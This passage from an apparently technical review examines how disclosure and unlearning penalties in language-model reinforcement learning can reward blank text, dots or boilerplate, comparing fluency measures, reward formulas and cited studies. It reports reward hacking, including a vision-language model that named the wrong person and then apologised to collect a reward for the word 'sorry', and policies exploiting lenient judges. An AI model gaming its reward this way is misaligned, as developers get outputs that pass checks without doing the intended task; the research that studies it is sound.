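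### The five outputs compared

Entries in bold are based on a published result or, for some readability-grade entries, the wording of the published scale. The others are inferred from the definitions. Perplexity is computed with a fixed copy of the original model.

| Measure | Empty string | Row of dots | Random words | Boilerplate | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | **Often the best score** | Good | Very poor | Fairly good | **Often worse than an empty string** |
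| Perplexity | **Very poor**, or undefined without the end token | **Very good if long** | **Poor** | Good | Good |
| N-gram entropy | Zero or undefined | **Very poor** | Best for its length | Good if long | Good if long |
| Gibberish classifier | Unpredictable | **Can pass** | Should fail | Passes | Passes |
| Acceptability classifier | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Should fail | Passes | Passes |
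| Readability grade | Unpredictable | **Lowest** | **Lowest** | **High** | **High** |

The weak spots in fluency measures matter more when the measures are used to reward a model than when they are used only to test it. A model that wasn't trained to lower its perplexity may never write a hundred dots, but optimisation will favour whatever text scores well. Rewarding low perplexity alone would encourage repetition, and rewarding entropy alone would encourage long strings of unrelated words.

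### Which measures work together

Perplexity and n-gram entropy work well together because random words have high perplexity and repeated dots have almost no entropy. Dividing the entropy by its maximum for a text of the same length removes most of the bias against short answers. The 15-word refusal then scores 1 and the dots score 0. One-word answers such as "Antwort" still need a separate check because they contain no word pairs.

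Adding an acceptability classifier to perplexity would help less, since both are mainly good at rejecting random words. A gibberish classifier works better with a punctuation rule, which takes little compute and catches text the classifier is known to miss. A readability grade can detect both dots and random words, so it is best paired with an explicit check for empty text. That check should also cover placeholders, which a test for zero length would miss. When Wang and colleagues asked Vicuna-13B for toxic paraphrases, it sometimes wrote "(Blank)" instead.

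Policy boilerplate passes all of these combinations, because none of the six measures tests usefulness. Less useful answers can even score higher on readability, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the model trained to refuse outscored the original model, which answered the same questions. Usefulness therefore needs its own test, such as the question in Balbastre and colleagues' rubric about whether an answer is "concrete, coherent, educational, or practical".

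## Reward designs that guard against collapse

Developers can add guards to a disclosure penalty to try to keep it from rewarding blank or meaningless text. Each guard rules out only some worthless outputs. The formula that combines a guard with the penalty also matters, because some formulas still give a blank answer a higher reward than a leak.

### Rules against empty text

The simplest guard is a rule that gives an empty output the lowest score. It takes almost no compute, but it blocks only that one output. Huang and colleagues' query rewriter had such a rule and still produced near-empty text.

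In *Keep It Private*, Bao and Carpuat (2024) trained language models to rewrite Reddit comments so that nobody could identify the author from the style. A rewrite received no reward if it was less than 0.8 or more than 1.4 times as long as the original, or if any three-word sequence appeared in it twice. These rules exclude empty strings, short fragments and long rows of dots, but a string of random words about as long as the original would pass.

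The rules also exclude some good writing. Bao and Carpuat illustrate the task with a spoiler warning of about 25 words and a rewrite of about 15, but the rewrite would fail their length rule. Ordinary prose can break a rule against repetition because it sometimes repeats a phrase such as "one of the". A length rule like this also needs an original text for comparison, and there is none when the prompt is a question about a person the model was trained to forget.

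### Adding a fluency term

A general measure of fluency can catch more kinds of bad text than a short list of rules. The simplest way to include one is to add it to the penalty:

*R* = −*a* · leak + *b* · fluency

Here, leak is 1 if the output reveals anything and 0 otherwise, fluency runs from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the weights *a* and *b*. The table applies the formula to answers about Bruce Lee, assuming that the fluency measure gives 0 to empty text and dots, though many measures don't. The last column multiplies (1 − leak) by fluency instead.

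| Output | Sum | *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 | *a* = 1, *b* = 1.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answer on the broader topic | *b* | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Refusal or policy boilerplate | *b* | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Empty string or row of dots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluent leak | *b* − *a* | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Garbled leak | −*a* | −1 | −1 | 0 |

When the reward is a weighted sum of non-disclosure and fluency, a fluent answer that doesn't leak gets the highest score whatever the weights. But the policy has to sample such an answer before training can reinforce it. If it samples only fluent leaks and an occasional blank, the blank scores higher whenever the non-disclosure weight *a* exceeds the fluency weight *b*.

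Under GRPO, a tiny change in the reward weights can reverse which outputs are reinforced. In a group of seven fluent leaks and one empty output, with *a* = 1, the empty output gets an advantage of +2.65 if *b* is 0.99 and −2.65 if *b* is 1.01. This happens because normalisation discards the size of the reward gap and keeps only its sign.

Blank outputs can become more likely even when the group contains a good answer, because GRPO reinforces any output that scores above the group's average. If nearly all outputs are fluent and a share *L* of them leak, the average is about *b* − *aL*. An empty output scores 0, so it gains probability as long as *L* is above *b*/*a*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, training favours blanks while more than half of the answers leak and discourages them once the leak rate falls below half. The run could then recover, provided that blanks don't already dominate the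 outputs.

Setting *b* above *a* solves this problem, but if *b* is too large, leaks can score higher than clean answers. For example, if the model's clean answers are clumsy and have a fluency of 0.6, while its leaks have a fluency of 1, the leaks score higher once *b* is more than 2.5 times *a*. This is a realistic risk if the fluency measure is perplexity under the original model, since that model may assign the forbidden answer a higher probability than any other text.

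Boilerplate and a useful answer both score *b*, so no choice of weights can separate them. A fluency term that works well may therefore replace language collapse with refusal collapse.

### Multiplying the terms

Multiplying the scores gives an empty output no more reward than a leak, so the policy gains nothing by switching from leaks to empty outputs. If each score is between 0 and 1, the product also can't fall below zero, however many guards the developer includes. Krishnan and Evans's stacked penalties, by contrast, could add up to more than the reward for a good post.

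A strict gate gives GRPO nothing to learn from when a group contains only leaks and blanks, because every reward is zero. In the earlier worked example, the reference model gave a useful clean answer 3% of the time and refused 1.8% of the time, so about 33% of groups of eight would contain at least one of these fluent, clean responses. If the reward also requires usefulness, and useful answers appear only once in 100,000 tries, about one group in 12,500 would contain an answer with a nonzero reward, so a strict gate usually needs a warm start.

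*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to find bad outputs so that the main model can be trained to produce them less often. In limited tests, selecting every output below a reward threshold worked worse than giving outputs smoothly increasing weight as their reward fell. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is partly because the threshold provides no signal when no sample falls below it.

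Bao and Carpuat combined their terms in a way that behaves like a product. Apart from the length and repetition rules, their reward is

3 log(privacy) + 2 log(meaning) + log(fluency) + log(grammar).

Adding the logarithms of the scores, instead of the scores themselves, makes a very low score on one term hard to offset with high scores on others. With weights of 3 for privacy and 2 for meaning, it ranks outputs in the same order as multiplying the scores, with privacy cubed and meaning squared. Suppose a near-empty rewrite scores 0.9 for privacy and 0.1 for meaning, a faithful one scores 0.4 and 0.8, and their other scores are equal. The near-empty rewrite ranks higher under a plain weighted sum, with 2.9 against 2.8, but much lower under the product, with 0.007 against 0.041.

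The privacy score measures how far the rewrite's style has moved from the original's, and the meaning score compares the content of the two texts. The fluency score combines the likelihood a language model assigns to the rewrite with the output of a classifier that is updated throughout training to detect the policy's output, which makes it harder to exploit than a fixed classifier. The grammar term has a weakness because it only checks whether a classifier gives the original and the rewrite the same label, so the rewrite of an ungrammatical comment earns the reward only if it is ungrammatical too.

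The reward for Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's anonymiser was a plain sum weighted heavily towards privacy, much like the one in the example. It also needed a utility floor and a length limit.

### Relying on a KL penalty

A KL penalty can take the place of a fluency term. In *TAROT*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2024) also trained a model to disguise authors, starting from a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to simplify text. The reward measured how much of the meaning survived and how much the style changed, with no separate score for fluency. They point out that obfuscating an entire text guarantees privacy but makes the text unusable. To prevent this, one of their two training methods used an explicit KL penalty, and the other imposed the same constraint implicitly.

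Zhao and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, to complete the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a classifier to reward text that wasn't toxic. Without the penalty, typical completions near the end of training were "member member" and "contributor contributor". With a KL coefficient of 10, they included "good man", "world leader" and "college professor".

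Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the toxicity classifier and the lack of anything to preserve fluency. The completions seem to come from models trained with RePULSe, which adds a form of gradient ascent to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the reward may not be the only cause. Even so, the experiment shows that repeated words can score well under a penalty on unwanted content, and that a KL penalty can prevent them.

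The results depended heavily on the size of the KL coefficient. Coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty. The formula for the best possible policy suggests why. If the classifier scores a harmless completion 10 points above a toxic one, a coefficient of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the harmless completion by *e*, or about 2.7. A coefficient of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000, so the KL penalty hardly limits the reward's effect.

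A developer can't simply copy the coefficient of 10, because disclosure penalties often use rewards between 0 and 1. On that scale, it changes the odds of a leak by only about 11%, so a model that leaked 95% of the time would still leak 94.5%. More generally, Zhao and colleagues explain that if the original model sometimes produces bad outputs, the best policy under a KL penalty does too, and reducing them further lowers the overall score.

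A KL penalty does little to discourage boilerplate because the original model already writes it. In a larger experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct with a KL coefficient of 0.2 on a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts. When asked how to steal a friend's car, the trained model called the question fascinating, then began to explain that it was a conversational AI without personal experiences. It gave nearly the same reply to three other harmful prompts. Such replies may be acceptable for harmful prompts, and the model still answered ordinary questions, such as one about the health benefits of water.

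### Rewarding a useful substitute

A usefulness term can reward the model for saying something true that doesn't reveal the secret. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested this on models that describe images. Their method, HFRU, makes a model forget what a dog or an elephant looks like and call it an animal instead.

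On forget prompts, the reward subtracts 0.3 for each forbidden word, such as "dog" or "puppy", and adds 0.5 if the caption contains a broader term, such as "animal". The table applies this reward to possible captions for a photo of a dog.

| Caption | Reward |
|---|---|
| "An animal on the grass." | 0.5 |
| "A dog, a friendly animal." | 0.2 |
| "A rabbit on the grass." | 0 |
| Empty string | 0 |
| "A dog on the grass." | −0.3 |

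With the bonus, a truthful caption scores well above an empty one. But the single word "animal" would earn as much as a full description, and a caption that names the dog once can still outscore an empty one if it also mentions an animal.

Jia and colleagues retrained the model without the bonus, one of the few direct tests of a usefulness term in unlearning. They repeated the test with photos of three public figures. The hallucination rate below is the share of answers that confidently name a wrong animal or person, and the forgetting rate is the share that avoid the forbidden words.

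| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Forgetting, objects | Hallucination, objects | Forgetting, faces | Hallucination, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 22.3% | 3.7% |
| Warm start only | 71.0% | 29.0% | 99.7% | 86.7% |
| Full method | 99.3% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 1.3% |
| Full method without the bonus | 97.8% | 27.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 97.8% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

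Jia and colleagues conclude that without the bonus, the model replaces forgotten concepts with unrelated ones. The warm start probably explains much of this, because it trained the model to call dogs rabbits and to give people the wrong names. The hallucination rate for objects was 29% after the warm start and 27% after further training without the bonus. The penalty alone apparently left the false answers in place because they contained no forbidden words. Adding the bonus removed nearly all of them. Training with only the penalty, without this warm start, would better test whether the penalty itself creates falsehoods.

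The bonus can have such a large effect because, under the formula for the best policy, a bonus of 0.5 with a KL coefficient of 0.01 multiplies the odds of "animal" against "rabbit" by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. The same factor applies to "animal" against an empty caption. Jia and colleagues prove that the bonus must lower the hallucination rate under perfect optimisation, as long as the original model sometimes uses the broader term. The proof assumes that a false caption never contains the broader term, but a false caption such as "A rabbit, a small animal" does contain it and gets the full bonus.

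The experiment provides less evidence about blank or garbled text. The automated judge accepts any caption that names no animal, so an empty caption would not count as a hallucination. For objects, gradient ascent scored 0% on hallucination but named the retained objects only 8% of the time. HFRU also changed only the part of the model that processes images and left the part that writes text alone, which probably helped preserve the model's grammar.

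For faces, Jia and colleagues had no natural equivalent of "animal" to reward, so they rewarded the word "sorry". Another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, learned to exploit this reward when they trained it by reinforcement learning alone. It would name the wrong person, say that this was incorrect, look again, and eventually apologise for the mistake. This earned the reward because the check was for the word, not for the refusal they wanted. The model hallucinated in 58.3% of answers. Teaching it a complete refusal sentence before reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 1%, because it made the refusal easier to find than the exploit.

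### Grading outputs in steps

A reward with several levels can still provide a learning signal where a strict gate would give none. In *ASRU*, Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train vision-language models to refuse questions about selected fictional people. They paired each question the model should refuse (a forget prompt) with a similar one it should still answer (a boundary prompt). The table shows the reward for each kind of answer. Overlap is ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the correct one.

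| Answer | Forget prompt | Boundary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the correct answer | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses | 1 | 0 |
| Overlaps partly | 0.5 if between 0 and 0.4 | 0.5 if above 0.6 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

To get the 0.5 reward, an output must share at least one word with the correct answer. Guang and colleagues included this condition so that garbled text wouldn't get a high reward. A row of dots shares no words with it and gets 0.1.

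Nonsense still scores more than a leak, which scores 0. If a group's forget answers were seven exact leaks and one row of dots, and the boundary answers were all equally good, GRPO's usual normalisation would give the dots an advantage of +2.65. A developer who uses steps has to decide how to score nonsense. If it scores higher than a leak, training can pass through nonsense on the way to a refusal. Giving both the same score brings back the problem seen with the gate, where some groups provide no signal.

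The overlap rule is also easy to satisfy. If the correct answer is "She works as a marine biologist in Lisbon", the word "a" has an overlap of about 0.22 and earns 0.5. The word "Lisbon" reveals the secret, but it has the same overlap and also earns 0.5 unless the matching rule catches it.

Guang and colleagues report that generation quality improved 5.8-fold on average over the strongest earlier methods. Most of this improvement probably comes from better forgetting rather than better writing. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 5 on whether it refused appropriately and whether it avoided leaking, and a correct answer scored 0 on both. Models trained with the earlier methods had forgotten very little, so most of their answers would have scored close to 0 however well written they were.

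The choice of judge also affected the size of the gain. On refusals, ASRU's score for the 8-billion-parameter model was 2.98 from GPT-4o-mini, 2.07 from GPT-5.1 and 1.30 from Claude 4.5. It led the other methods under all three judges. Three human annotators gave it 2.33.

### Prompts the model must still answer

The most informative part of the ASRU study is its test on boundary prompts, in which Guang and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured overlap with the correct answers. Activation steering, the stage before reinforcement learning, shifts the model's activations towards the pattern that unfamiliar faces produce.

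| Version | Overlap, forgotten people | Overlap, retained people | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.600 | 0.570 | — |
| Full method | 0.398 | 0.540 | 3.01 |
| No activation steering | 0.553 | 0.546 | 0.27 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.577 | 0.556 | 0.38 |
| No boundary prompts | 0.225 | 0.227 | 4.18 |

Without boundary prompts, the model lost more than half of what it should have kept, yet its quality score was the highest. The score covers only forget prompts and rewards refusal, so a model that refuses far too much scores very well, and a developer who relied on that score alone would choose the worst model.

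The prompts also have to resemble the forbidden ones, as in RULE. When Guang and colleagues replaced half of the boundary prompts with unrelated material, overlap for retained people fell from 0.54 to 0.50, and when they replaced all of them, it fell to 0.30. Jia and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they removed the reward for retained faces. The model then named 80.6% of those faces correctly, down from 99.7%.

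Boundary prompts weaken forgetting somewhat, since the full ASRU method left more overlap on forgotten people than the version without these prompts. They also don't directly control what the model writes on forget prompts, so it could learn to answer every boundary question well and still output dots when asked about Bruce Lee.

ASRU's ablations support the boundary prompts and the warm start, but they don't isolate the rule against zero overlap, so they can't show whether that rule affected the quality of the text.

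### Using a judge as the guard

A language model can judge usefulness in ways that a word list can't, and Balbastre and colleagues used one to penalise degenerate avoidance. But a policy trained against a judge tends to exploit that judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how often this happens in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions each paired with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer.

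In some runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76–83% of criteria. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three models on a panel rejected.

| Training judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
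|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The training reward kept rising under the weaker judge, while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The stronger judge greatly reduced the problem but made the same kinds of mistake. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or gave credit for matching the general topic without checking the exact point.

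A judge meant to guard against empty filler would have a serious weakness if it accepted loose matches on topic, because boilerplate that mentions martial arts a few times could pass as useful. If the judge makes this mistake even occasionally, GRPO will reinforce the boilerplate that gets through.

A better judge can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Even with the stronger judge, the trained policy scored higher than the original when models graded with the rubric, but lower when they graded overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, so the policy learned to include more of it. A disclosure penalty pushes a policy towards saying less, so its rubric would need to guard against that instead.

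Mahmoud and colleagues' reward formula gives credit for every good property present and every bad property absent, so it could reward an empty answer for revealing nothing. None of the rubrics in their experiments included bad properties, but a rubric for disclosure would need them. Suppose it has four equally weighted criteria, three for details that the answer must not reveal and one for usefulness. An empty answer scores 0.75. A useful answer that reveals one of the details also scores 0.75, and one that reveals two scores 0.5. The developer could avoid this by giving the usefulness criterion more weight, or by multiplying the usefulness score by the privacy score.

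Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and compare the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. A smaller gap suggests that the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In their experiments, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. But the signal could fail badly under language collapse, because a policy that writes the same row of dots with or without the rubric would have a gap of zero, the best possible value.

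In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge to detect when a policy starts to exploit them. A good similar test for disclosure penalties would use a judge deliberately biased toward boilerplate. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to prevent exploitation by repairing faults in a rubric before training begins.

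*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some rubric criteria at random at each training step, which makes it harder for a policy to learn to exploit a fixed list. But if a rubric has only one criterion for usefulness, a row of dots would again earn full marks whenever that criterion was removed. A developer using this method with a disclosure penalty would probably need to keep the usefulness criterion at every step.
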